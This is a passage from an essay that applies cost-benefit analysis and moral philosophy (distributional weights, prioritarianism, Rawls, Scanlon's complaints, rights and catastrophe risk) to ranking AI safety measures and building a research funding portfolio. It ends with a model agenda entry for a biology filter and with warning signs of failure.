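Suppose the welfare figures in our example were incomes in thousands of pounds. The badly off would have a weight of 4^1.3, or about 6.1, and everyone else a weight of 1. The filter would have a weighted gain of 443 and the upgrade a weighted gain of 151. The identity check, which has the largest unweighted gain, would have a weighted loss of 246, so it would be worse than doing nothing.

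In 2023, the United States government adopted a similar formula with an exponent of 1.4, despite a letter of opposition from every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis. The Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) still defends the idea on the grounds that economic analysis tends to emphasise efficiency over people's welfare.

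The main objection to weights is that they can justify wasteful ways of helping the poor. With a weight of 6.1, a government could justify spending £6,000 of typical taxpayers' money to give a poor household something worth £1,000. The household would rather have £2,000 in cash, which would also save the taxpayers £4,000. Supporters can answer that governments often don't offer the cash, so the comparison relies on a hypothetical payment, as the Kaldor-Hicks test does.

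Economists also disagree about the exponent. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that there is no objective way to compare people's wellbeing, so choosing weights requires judgement. He also expects that older people should usually have smaller weights than younger people with the same income, partly because they have fewer years left. In his prioritarian argument for a shorter delay, Bostrom instead gave extra weight to people with fewer years left.

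In our example, the filter ranks first for any exponent above about 0.1, so the exact value matters little. *The Green Book* requires analysts to present weighted and unweighted figures together, which lets readers see how much a ranking depends on the weights.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Distributional weights reflect the fact that an extra pound usually benefits a rich person less than a poor one. Prioritarianism also gives the same gain in welfare more weight when it goes to someone worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the priority view and contrasted it with utilitarianism. A utilitarian favours the badly off only when they would gain more from help, while a prioritarian may help them even when they would gain less.

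One way to rank safety measures is to add up the square roots of everyone's welfare under each one. Raising someone's welfare from 25 to 29 then adds 0.39 to the sum, while raising it from 100 to 104 adds only 0.20.

One argument for the priority view is that it avoids a problem with valuing equality for its own sake. If everyone in our example fell to 25, inequality would disappear. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would have to say that this change was good in one way, even though it helped nobody. On the priority view, nothing about the change is good, and the sum of square roots falls from 950 to 500.

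But the view does not specify how much priority to give, and Parfit accepted that we have to use our judgement. If we add logarithms instead of square roots, the filter still comes first, but the identity check falls below the upgrade and becomes worse than no measure. So anyone who ranks measures this way should try several formulas.

We also have to decide what makes someone worse off. Parfit imagined choosing between treating a painful illness that occasionally affects the rich and subsidising holidays for the poor. The rich people who fall ill have the more urgent need, although their lives have gone better overall. Similarly, a specialist who needs the unfiltered model to study a disease that is killing her may have a more urgent need than someone whose life has been worse overall.

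Risk is a further problem for the priority view. McCarthy, who argues that the view fails on both ethical and conceptual grounds, observes that early discussions mostly left risk out. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to raise one person's welfare from 100 to 150 or lower it to 52. Her expected welfare rises to 101, but the expected square root of her welfare falls from 10 to 9.7. The formula therefore counts against a treatment that is a good bet for her and affects nobody else.

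We could take the square root of her expected welfare instead, which would favour the treatment. But the same method would favour the risky medicine for Adam and Bill, the two children in Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's example, even though one of them would certainly end up severely impaired.

### Looking only at the worst off

The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit its worst-off members. He asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in society they would have. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, in case it turned out to be theirs. In our example, this rule means choosing the filter, because it raises the badly off to 29. The specialists' loss of 12 doesn't count, because at 88 they are still far better off.

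The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to reach a different conclusion. He argued that if people had an equal chance of being anyone, they would choose the highest average welfare. The identity check has the higher average, at 95.1 compared with 94.9 for the filter. Rawls replied that people behind the veil would have no basis for assigning those probabilities.

The usual objection to Rawls is that his principle lets a tiny gain for the worst off outweigh any loss to everyone else. If another measure raised the badly off to 29.1 but took 20 from each of the other 90 people, it would rank above the filter under his principle. Rawls answered that he meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, where he did not expect such choices to arise. Such choices can easily arise with a single safety measure, so his principle is a better guide to sharing the overall gains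 from AI than to choosing between filters.

### Comparing individual complaints

Another way to protect individuals is to compare their complaints one at a time. According to Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. On one natural interpretation, we should find the strongest individual complaint against each option, then choose the option for which that complaint is weakest.

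If we measure complaints by how much each person loses, the upgrade comes first and the filter last. But a loss may matter more to someone who is already badly off. Someone who falls from 25 to 15 could then have a stronger complaint than someone who falls from 100 to 88, which would put the filter ahead of the identity check.

Scanlon supports this approach with the example of Jones, a television worker who is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes and upsetting millions of viewers. Their combined disappointment might outweigh his pain, but most people think we should rescue him anyway.

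If we never add up complaints, however, even a billion people who each gain 4 cannot justify a loss of 12 to one specialist. A compromise is to add up only claims that are large enough relative to the strongest opposing claim. In our example, each gain of 4 is a third of a specialist's loss. If the cut-off is a quarter, the winners' gains count, and their total of 360 outweighs the specialists' total loss of 120. If the cut-off is a half, the gains don't count and the specialists' complaint prevails.

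Because safety measures mostly change risks, we also have to decide whether a complaint depends on someone's prospects or on what eventually happens to them. Steuwer examines three cases by the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In each, the government can stop an epidemic in a way that means Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, loses his leg, or in a way that puts 40 million Californians at risk.

| Case | Risk to the Californians |
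|---|---|
| Dust | Dust will kill the one person who has a certain genetic trait, but nobody knows who that is |
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel will kill one person at random |
| Guns | Each person has a separate 1 in 40 million chance of being shot dead |

If complaints depend on the risk each named person seems to face, every Californian's complaint is trivial, so the government should save Bob's leg in all three cases. But if they depend on outcomes, the person who dies in Dust or Wheel has a much stronger complaint than Bob.

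Steuwer defends a position between the two. In Dust, one person already has the trait and is certain to die if the government releases the dust, so that person's complaint outweighs Bob's. In Wheel and Guns, nobody faces more than a 1 in 40 million chance of death when the government decides, so it may save Bob's leg. A critic could object that the government knows just as little about the victim in Wheel as in Dust, and that one person dies in both cases.

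Guns is also awkward for people who judge by outcomes, because there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies. Steuwer suggests that they discount each complaint by the chance that nobody will have it. The worst-off Californian's complaint would then count at 63 per cent of its full strength, and the second worst-off's at 26 per cent. If they instead ignored complaints unless someone was certain to be harmed, a remote possibility could change their judgement. Suppose a coin toss will harm one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. The coin could also land on its edge and harm neither, but Steuwer thinks that remote possibility shouldn't change our judgement.

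An engineered epidemic could resemble Dust or Wheel. If it were mainly dangerous to people with a rare immune condition, they would already face a much higher risk than everyone else. On Steuwer's view, they would have a stronger complaint against an unfiltered model than people whose infection depended purely on chance, even if nobody could yet name anyone in either group.

### Rights as limits

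None of these criteria depends on how a measure causes a loss. On a rights-based view, we first rule out measures that violate someone's rights and then rank the rest by one of the other criteria. DeMartino points out that medicine now often puts patients' rights before their welfare. He also cites the objection that harming people without their consent to benefit others treats them merely as a means.

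Welfare figures alone can't show whether a measure violates a right. Few people would say a company violates the specialists' rights by refusing to sell them an unfiltered model, even if they lose 12 as a result. The specialists would have a much stronger objection if they lost the same amount because the government searched their laboratories without legal authority. Similarly, the United States government's order cutting foreign nationals off from Claude Fable 5 raised a question about discrimination that we couldn't settle by estimating their losses.

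An absolute right would forbid even one unlawful search that could prevent a deadly epidemic. Many defenders of rights therefore allow them to give way when the harm at stake is large enough. They then have to explain why 1,000 deaths would justify a search if 999 would not. They can reply that a vague limit is still useful, because most decisions are not close to it.

Rights against risk also need limits, since a right to face no risk of death would forbid driving. A developer could reasonably accept a cap on the risk it imposes on others, but it could not promise to impose no risk.

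### What a small chance of catastrophe changes

Suppose there is also a small chance, *p*, of a catastrophe that would reduce everyone's welfare to zero, and that only the filter prevents it. Expected welfare under the upgrade, the identity check or no measure is then (1 − *p*) times the earlier figure.

| Criterion | Earlier ranking | Effect of the catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 3, 2, 1 | The filter comes first if *p* is above 0.21% |
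| Sum of square roots | 2, 3, 1 | Same order, but the filter's lead grows |
| Prospects of the worst-off group | 2, 1, 3 | Same order, but the filter's lead grows |
| Largest loss in anyone's prospects | 1, 3, 2 | The filter passes the identity check above 2.2% and ties with the upgrade from 12% |

At a risk of 12 per cent, the filter and no measure are equally good for specialists, because a guaranteed welfare of 88 is worth as much to them as an 88 per cent chance of 100. Above 12 per cent, the filter improves even the specialists' prospects.

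Scanlon's test also requires us to compare complaints against different options. If we measure each person's complaint against an option by comparing that option with the one that is best for them, the filter ranks first once *p* exceeds about 6.3 per cent. At that point, the specialists' complaint against the filter is as strong as the public's complaint against the upgrade.

If we ranked measures by their worst possible outcome instead of by people's prospects, the filter would rank first even if *p* were one in a billion, because either of the other measures could leave everyone at zero. If every measure left some chance of catastrophe, this rule could not rank them. For people who accept rights with limits, the catastrophe might also be bad enough to justify a measure that they would otherwise rule out.

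These figures count only the 100 people in the example. Suppose the catastrophe would also prevent future lives worth 100 times the society's present welfare. The filter would then produce the highest expected total if *p* were above about 0.002 per cent, a hundredth of the earlier threshold. Someone with a person-affecting view would keep the threshold at 0.21 per cent.

Standard appraisal methods can overlook rare disasters. *The Green Book 2026* warns that confidence intervals and "P90" values often do not capture them. The actual cost has a 90 per cent chance of staying below the P90 value, so a disaster with a 5 per cent chance may not affect that value at all.

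The British government also allows for catastrophe when it discounts future benefits. *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes a catastrophic risk of 1.0 per cent a year, which by itself reduces the value of a benefit 50 years away by about 40 per cent. But this risk can come from events not directly connected to the project, such as natural disasters. An analyst would need to estimate separately the main benefit of a measure designed to prevent a catastrophe, because the discount rate doesn't capture it.

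### Adding up small risk reductions

Many safety measures help each person so little that the case for them depends on adding up the benefits. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of death by 1 in 100 million for each of 8 billion people. It saves 80 lives on average, and a criterion based on total welfare counts all of them. But if we compare people's prospects one at a time, the benefit to any one person is trivial next to the harm to a biologist who loses a career.

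If the deaths would be independent accidents, judging by outcomes changes the answer, because without the safeguard about 80 people would die, and each would have a very strong complaint. But if the safeguard lowers the chance of a single catastrophe that kills everyone, it will almost certainly make no difference to anyone. If we discount complaints by how unlikely the harm is, each person's complaint is then tiny, so the safeguard seems much less important, although it saves the same number of lives on average. People who reject adding up complaints have to accept this result or explain why preventing a catastrophe is different.

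Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* considers whether small benefits to enough people can outweigh one person's life. Many people say no, yet they take small risks for small benefits all the time. Suppose each of 100 million people would accept a 1 in 100 million chance of death for a minor convenience. If the government gives them what they want, it causes one death on average, but if it refuses because a life matters more than any number of conveniences, it overrules them all.

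The example makes it harder to claim that we should never add up different people's gains and losses, but it doesn't show that the government may sacrifice a biologist's career. Each person in the example accepts a risk in return for a benefit to themselves, whereas the biologist may bear a large, certain loss mainly for other people's benefit.

The answer can also depend on whether we judge measures separately or together. Suppose 1,000 safeguards each lower everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Someone who ignores trivial benefits might reject every one of them, although together they would lower the chance by one percentage point. We should therefore assess all the safeguards that address the same risk together, and add up the burdens they place on each person, because a biologist who could tolerate one of them might be unable to work under all 1,000.

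## Building a broad research portfolio and recording its costs

A funder that has ranked research projects still has to decide how to divide its money among them. Giving everything to the top project is rarely best, for several separate reasons, and someone who accepts one can reject another.

| Reason to fund several directions | When it applies | Criteria that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Each extra dollar in a direction achieves less than the one before | Any criterion that adds up benefits, with or without extra weight for the worse off |
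| Uncertain assumptions | The directions depend on different assumptions about AI | The same criteria |
| Options for later | The funder will learn more before it has to commit | Any criterion that judges by expected results |
| Losses that even out | Different people lose from different measures | Criteria that look at each person, such as the Pareto test |
| Doubt about ethics | Plausible criteria favour different projects | None in particular; the funder needs a way to combine them |

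### Diminishing returns

Suppose a funder has $14 million for research on monitoring AI systems, on filters and on compensation schemes. Spending *x* million dollars on one of these areas yields *a*√*x* units of benefit, so quadrupling the money only doubles the benefit. The value of *a* is 3 for monitoring, 2 for filters and 1 for compensation.

The best split makes an extra dollar equally useful in every direction, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving money. An extra dollar adds *a*/(2√*x*), which is equal across directions when funding is proportional to *a*². The squares are 9, 4 and 1, so the best shares are 64, 29 and 7 per cent. This split yields 14 units, compared with 11.2 if monitoring gets all the money and 13.0 if each direction gets the same amount.

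This argument for breadth doesn't depend on risk aversion or a concern for fairness, but the choice of ethical criterion can change the shares. For example, if compensation research mainly helps people who are badly off, a prioritarian might count its benefits double, which would raise its best share from 7 to 24 per cent.

Returns sometimes increase before they start to diminish. A lone researcher in a field may achieve little until others join. If compensation research needed more than $1 million of preparation before it produced anything, the funder would do better to drop it and divide the money between monitoring and filters.

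The calculation applies to the field as a whole, so a small funder should also look at what others support. If other funders have already put $9 million into monitoring and nothing into filters, another $1 million would add about 0.5 units if spent on monitoring and 2 units if spent on filters. A small funder can therefore reasonably back a single neglected direction, and a researcher can specialise in what they do best, while the field stays broad.

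### Betting on different assumptions

Nobody knows how the most dangerous future AI systems will work. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) therefore argues that research teams should start from different assumptions, so that at least some of them are more likely to be right. Researchers can learn a lot from testing present systems if future ones resemble them, but otherwise theory or work on a different design may be more useful. Teams also disagree about whether to define concepts such as harm explicitly or let an AI learn them from human feedback.

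On this view, a project is more valuable if it relies on a reasonable assumption that other teams have neglected. Krakovna defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial theoretical work on these grounds, and wanted more research on AI systems built from separate parts. Another suggestion was to hold a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check, so that a funder's favourite assumptions would not determine every grant.

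Several of Krakovna's examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Companies have since built their leading systems by first training a model on huge amounts of text. A field that had studied only reinforcement learning in 2017 would have been badly prepared for these systems.

Some people object that the portfolio argument misapplies a rule from finance. Investors spread their money because they will accept a lower average return to reduce variance, the spread of possible results. On this view, someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should ignore variance and choose whatever lowers the catastrophe's probability most.

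That principle is sound, but following it often leads to a broad portfolio anyway. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that future AI will resemble today's, and a funder can pay for two teams. Each team has a 50 per cent chance of finding a way to prevent a catastrophe if its assumption about this is correct, and no chance if it is wrong. If both teams share the correct assumption, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, provided that one team's failure doesn't make the other's more likely.

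| What the teams assume | Chance of preventing the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both assume that future AI will be similar | 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% |
| One assumes that it will be similar, the other that it will be different | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% |

The funder should back one team of each kind because this makes a catastrophe less likely. Both teams should assume similarity only if its probability is above two-thirds.

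Concentrating research on one assumption can still be right if unfinished research is useless. Suppose one team could never complete a solution, but two teams working together would have a 75 per cent chance. Assigning each team a different assumption would guarantee failure. People who argue about variance may really disagree about how soon the returns to research start to diminish.

A funder also needs breadth when success depends on several steps. A monitoring method prevents harm only if it works, a company adopts it, and someone acts on its warnings. If each step has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 12.5 per cent. Improving one step by 45 percentage points raises that to about 24 per cent, while improving every step by 15 points raises it to about 27 per cent. A funder that supports only technical work may therefore achieve less than one that also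 studies why companies leave existing safeguards unused.

### Keeping options open

Funders often learn more before they have to spend most of their money. Suppose two methods of controlling AI each have a 50 per cent chance of working. A full research programme on either costs $10 million and prevents $40 million of harm if the method works. Completing both would be pointless because the methods do the same job. A funder that picks one now can expect a net gain of $10 million.

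A $1 million pilot study can show whether a method works. If a funder has two methods to choose from, tests one, and switches to the other untested if the pilot fails, its expected gain is $19 million. Testing both at once raises the expected gain to $20.5 million. Running the second pilot only if the first fails would raise it to $21 million, but takes longer. The case for starting both together is therefore strongest when time is short. After the pilots, the funder should narrow its spending.

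A funder can also pay to design a harsh measure and leave the decision to adopt it for later. Bostrom and colleagues want drastic action to be possible if a failure of international coordination would otherwise cause a catastrophe. This might require a workable plan for intensive global surveillance, or for suppressing dangerous scientific knowledge. Nearly everyone would lose privacy under global surveillance, so the funder should also count the chance that a government uses the plan unnecessarily.

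### Whether losses even out

A broad set of measures might also be fairer to the people who lose from some of them, because losses may even out over many decisions. This argument goes back at least to 1941, when Hicks suggested that consistently making changes that pass the compensation test would probably leave nearly everyone better off in the end. Polinsky (1972), in *Probabilistic Compensation Criteria*, restated the idea in terms of probability and used it to develop a "quasi-Paretian" criterion.

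The filter in the previous section's example gave most people 4 units of welfare and took 12 from one person in ten. Suppose a government adopts *n* such measures, and each person has a separate 10 per cent chance of losing from each one. Someone who loses from *k* of them ends up with a total of 4*n* − 16*k* units, so they are worse off overall if they lose from more than a quarter of the measures.

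| Number of measures | Average total gain | Chance of losing overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 10% |
| 3 | 7.2 | 27% |
| 10 | 24 | 7% |
| 20 | 48 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 120 | 0.1% |

The chance of a net loss is higher after three measures than after one because a single loss of 12 outweighs two gains of 4. The evening-out argument is therefore little reassurance when there are only a few measures.

Even after 50 measures, about 1,000 people in a population of a million would be worse off. A post on Econlib (2009) criticises economists who claim that efficient policies benefit everyone in the long run. It argues that this claim isn't credible in a world of billions of people, some with very unusual preferences.

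Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, defend a weaker claim with simulations of public spending. Their simulated governments adopted up to 100 projects, each worth more than it cost. The benefits went to people chosen at random, while everyone shared the costs roughly as Americans share income tax. After about 20 projects, around 90 per cent of people had gained overall, and further projects hardly increased that percentage. The richest tenth paid about 70 per cent of the costs but were no more likely than others to benefit. When everyone paid the same amount, most simulations ended with no losers.

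The results were fairly robust to bad forecasts. When each project had a 40 per cent chance of costing more than it was worth, an average of 78 per cent of people were still better off overall, compared with 87 per cent when the chance was 1 per cent.

Letting wins and losses compound did more damage. Zerbe and Scott ran simulations in which each win made a person more likely to benefit from the next project, and each loss made them less likely to. When these adjustments were below 10 per cent, at least nine people in ten ended up better off in 91 per cent of simulations. That share fell to 60 per cent across all simulations with adjustments below 30 per cent. In a later draft, *A Foundation for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Zerbe (2023) argues that this kind of reasoning can justify cost-benefit analysis as a whole, though not each project separately.

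Losses from AI safeguards could be much less evenly spread than losses from the projects in these simulations. Suppose a tenth of the population are specialists who each have a 50 per cent chance of losing from any given measure, while everyone else has a chance of about 5.6 per cent. On average, one person in ten still loses from each measure. But after 20 measures, 98 per cent of the specialists are worse off overall, and hardly anyone else is.

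A funder can check for this by recording which people lose from each measure and comparing the records. If two measures each hurt 10 per cent of people and the losses were unrelated, about 1 per cent would lose from both. If a survey finds that 8 per cent lost from both, the losses fall mostly on the same people. The funder should then add up each group's gains and losses across all the measures.

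Even unrelated losses won't even out if they are too large for later gains to repay, or if people die before those gains arrive.

The necessary records are often missing. In *Attention to Distribution in U.S. Regulatory Analysis*, Robinson, Hammitt and Zeckhauser reviewed several government analyses and found little information about who gains and who loses. When agencies did provide some, they often showed how the health effects were distributed but not how the costs were.

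Zerbe and Scott suggest that funders use the record of past projects to see whether the same people keep losing and, if so, choose later projects that help them. They also argue that finding and compensating each project's losers separately often costs more than the project gains. For example, if several filters have burdened biologists, it may be cheaper to fund one good system for giving them safe access than to calculate each biologist's losses from each filter.

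People can sometimes protect themselves in advance against losses from a policy. *In Defense of the Kaldor-Hicks Criterion* (Mukoyama, 2023) considers a policy that would give one group 11 units of income and take 1 from another. Both groups start with 5, so they would end up with 16 and 4. If they know the policy is possible, the likely losers can buy a claim from the likely winners, which pays out if the policy goes ahead. When the policy is very improbable, the claim costs almost nothing and pays 6, so both groups end up with 10 if the policy happens. The more likely the policy is, the more the losers have to pay for the claim beforehand.

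This works only for people who can buy such a claim. Mukoyama observes that the very rich can probably protect themselves against a tax increase, while unemployed workers can't protect themselves against a benefit cut. Similarly, a large drug company might negotiate a contract that pays out if a filter blocks its work, but a graduate student could not.

### When ethical criteria disagree

A funder that can't decide between ethical criteria still has to spend its budget. Suppose it has $10 million and gives a 60 per cent probability to the view that total welfare is what matters and 40 per cent to the view that we should help the worst off. The table shows how much good the whole budget would do in each project, according to each view. We can assume that half the money does half as much good.

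| Project | Total welfare | Worst off |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger filters against catastrophic misuse | 10 | 2 |
| Safeguards for poorly served languages | 1 | 10 |
| More precise filters | 7 | 7 |

Three ways of dealing with the disagreement produce different budgets.

| Method | What it funds | Total welfare | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Precise filters, $10 million | 7 | 7 |
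| Bargain between views | Precise filters, $9.2 million; stronger filters, $0.8 million | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Split the budget by worldview | Stronger filters, $6 million; languages, $4 million | 6.4 | 5.2 |

An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly an ethical view recommends it. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, we treat uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about facts. We multiply the score each view gives an option by the probability that the view is correct, then add the results. Precise filters have an expected score of 7.0, stronger filters 6.8 and language safeguards 4.6.

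This method requires a common scale, and it is unclear where one would come from. Suppose a believer in total welfare also counts future generations and says that all the scores in that column should be ten times as large. Stronger filters would then score 60.8 and precise filters only 44.8. A very improbable view can also determine the decision. If a third view had a probability of 1 per cent but its scores were a thousand times as large as the others', the project it ranks highest would get all the money.

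The bargaining method imagines a representative for each view. In this example, if they fail to agree, each spends a share of the budget on their favourite project, which gives them scores of 6.4 and 5.2. The Nash bargaining solution is the allocation that maximises the product of their gains over those scores. Multiplying one view's scores by ten doesn't change the solution, so the representatives don't need a common scale.

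They do need to agree on what happens without a deal, and this can decide the outcome. If the more probable view would control the whole budget without a deal, its representative could score 10 by refusing to bargain, and all the money would go to stronger filters. The funder has to choose and defend this starting point, as with the baseline for a safety measure.

Splitting the budget is simpler and protects less probable views from being outvoted. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, uses a version of this approach to divide money between causes such as global health and catastrophic risks. But a strict split can miss a good compromise. In the example, supporters of both views would prefer to pool the money and spend it on precise filters. A fixed split also gives a view 40 per cent of the budget even in a year when its supporters have no good projects to fund. Letting the managers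 of the separate budgets trade with each other would reduce both problems.

Bostrom and colleagues instead ask how new circumstances should change people's existing priorities, whatever those are. If someone normally gives an objective a weight of *X*, then *f*(*X*) is the weight they should give it in the new circumstances. They call this a "vector field", a mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point.

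In one example, superintelligence makes the world enormously rich. A government that cares a lot about animals might discourage factory farming even before then, while one that cares only slightly might wait until it is so rich that it hardly notices the cost. Both governments move in the same direction despite their different values.

A research funder can use the same reasoning. Suppose three funders spend 20, 40 and 60 per cent of their budgets on preventing misuse. New evidence that AI can help design pathogens might justify each of them adding ten percentage points, and they wouldn't have to settle which original share was right. But a new funder would still not know what share to start with.

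The approach also fails if people change their preferences in different directions in response to the same news. Suppose we learn that superintelligence could soon make people live much longer. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may want faster progress, while someone who cares mainly about future generations may still prefer caution. Bostrom and colleagues accept that if the holders of each view responded in their own way, *f* would be just a "lookup table", and analysts would have to study the views separately.

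They also exclude changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For instance, new technology might give two countries more reason to attack each other. Both would have moved in the same direction, but recommending that both attack more would be useless to them.

For most funders, separate budgets with trading are probably the best place to start, because they don't require a common scale or agreement about ethics. The vector field approach can then help funders adjust those budgets when the evidence changes.

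### A model agenda entry

Funders should state which criterion they used so that readers who prefer another can redo the ranking. Banzhaf (2023), in *Distribution and Disputation*, draws on the history of economics to argue similarly that analysts should be as open as possible about their value judgements and leave political decisions to others. Banzhaf thinks analysts can't avoid such judgements as easily as some earlier economists supposed. When Wesley Mitchell founded the National Bureau of Economic Research in 1920, he forbade it to make policy recommendations, and in the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that comparing different people's welfare had no place in economic science.

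Some legal scholars think the analysis of a rule should leave out who bears the losses. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell have argued since 1994 that rules should aim at efficiency, because the income tax is a more efficient way to redistribute money. *Regulation and Distribution* (2018) argues in response that the tax system has not adequately compensated people who lose from environmental and safety rules, and that a deadlocked Congress is unlikely to change this. A research funder cannot tax anyone, so it has even less reason to assume that someone else will compensate the people who lose.

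Ignoring them can also put a useful rule at risk. The article describes how opponents of the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's limits on emissions from power stations, campaigned on the plight of coal miners. In California, groups representing poor and minority communities opposed a market in carbon permits because they feared it would leave their neighbourhoods polluted. They failed to stop it, but the state agreed to monitor local pollution more closely.

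The following entry shows what a funder might record about research on a biology filter. The figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to fund research on the filter. Any decision to switch it on is separate. |
| Criterion | Total benefit, with a second ranking by largest individual loss |
| Baseline | The same model, released on the same day without a filter. A second estimate uses a three-month delay. |
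| Beneficiaries | Everyone at risk from an engineered epidemic. The benefit is about $4 million a year, mostly from a small reduction in the chance of a very large disaster. |
| Losers | 10,000 biologists; patients whose treatments arrive later |
| Size of loss | About $440 a year for each of 5,000 biologists in virology and toxicology, and $100 for each of the others; $2.7 million in total. Unknown for patients. |
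| Certainty of loss | High for biologists, low for patients |
| Losses from other measures | Most of these biologists have already lost from two earlier filters. |
| Possible compensation | Vetted access to the full model; automatic credits for harmless requests that the filter blocks. None for patients. |
| Research to shrink the cost | $500,000 for a classifier that can better distinguish ordinary virology from dangerous work |
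| People consulted | 30 biologists, including 10 from small laboratories and 10 who have stopped using the model; a patients' group; biosecurity specialists. Most virologists objected, and the funder has published its replies. |
| What would end the work | After one year, the filter still blocks over 30 per cent of virologists' harmless test questions; or a freely available model gives the same dangerous help; or the expected benefit falls below the remaining losses. |
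| Reviewer | A named person outside the project, who can reject the entry |

Research to reduce the cost needs its own estimate. If the new classifier has a 50 per cent chance of halving the biologists' losses, it would save an average of $675,000 a year. The study would then pay for itself within nine months of the filter's introduction, even if the public gained nothing from it. Even someone who thinks the filter should not exist has reason to consider the study if they expect a company to use the filter anyway.

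An entry should cover the harm people suffer without the measure as carefully as the burdens the measure creates. Aagaard (2025), in *Compensating Regulatory Losers*, argues that scholars of compensation have mostly considered the costs of obeying regulations and ignored the injuries that regulations leave unaddressed, and so treat a company's past windfalls as permanent entitlements. In the model entry, the $4 million is a benefit only because people currently face the risk of an epidemic, so the funder could equally describe it as a loss those people suffer under the baseline.

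The conditions for ending the work should be set before it starts, because researchers who have spent two years on a filter will be reluctant to conclude that nobody should use it. The conditions should also be specific enough for an outsider to check. "If the costs become excessive" is too vague, because the people running the project could always say that the costs were still acceptable.

The reviewer needs real authority. *Regulation and Distribution* compares three orders by President Clinton. The order on cost-benefit analysis, which a powerful White House office enforced, helped transform American regulation. The orders on environmental justice and on the powers of the states had no comparable office behind them and made hardly any difference. A funder that asks for a list of losers but funds projects without one should expect many applicants to omit it.

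### Signs of failure

The most obvious warning sign is an agenda that lists hardly any losers. Some measures have no losers, but if 40 out of 50 entries list none, the researchers probably haven't looked. Vague entries are nearly as bad, because "Some users may experience inconvenience" could describe a student who has to rephrase a question or a virologist who has to abandon a project.

A funder can also go wrong by giving a veto to organised groups that stand to lose from the research. A developer that has profited from selling an unfiltered model will describe any filter as a loss, and it can afford to send someone to every meeting. The funder should record the loss and answer the objection, but it doesn't have to stop the research. If developers can vote on which projects go ahead, they can protect their interests in a way that the people at risk from their products cannot.

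The survey will also underestimate the loss from the filter if only biologists with vetted access answer it. They are easy to find because the developer already knows them, but they have lost the least.

A research portfolio can look broad even when most of its projects depend on the same assumption. For example, ten projects with different names might all assume that people can understand an AI's written reasoning. To check for this, a funder can list each project's main assumptions and ask which projects would fail if one of them were false. If eight of the ten would fail together, the funder is relying almost entirely on that one assumption.

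Promises about the future need checking too. If several entries rely on losses evening out, someone should be adding up each group's total. Any promised compensation should appear in a budget. Funders should also look at how often their stopping conditions take effect. Suppose 30 projects each have an independent one-in-five chance of meeting a stopping condition within a year. The chance that none does is about 1 in 800, so if all 30 are still running after a year, the funder should find out whether anyone has been checking the conditions.
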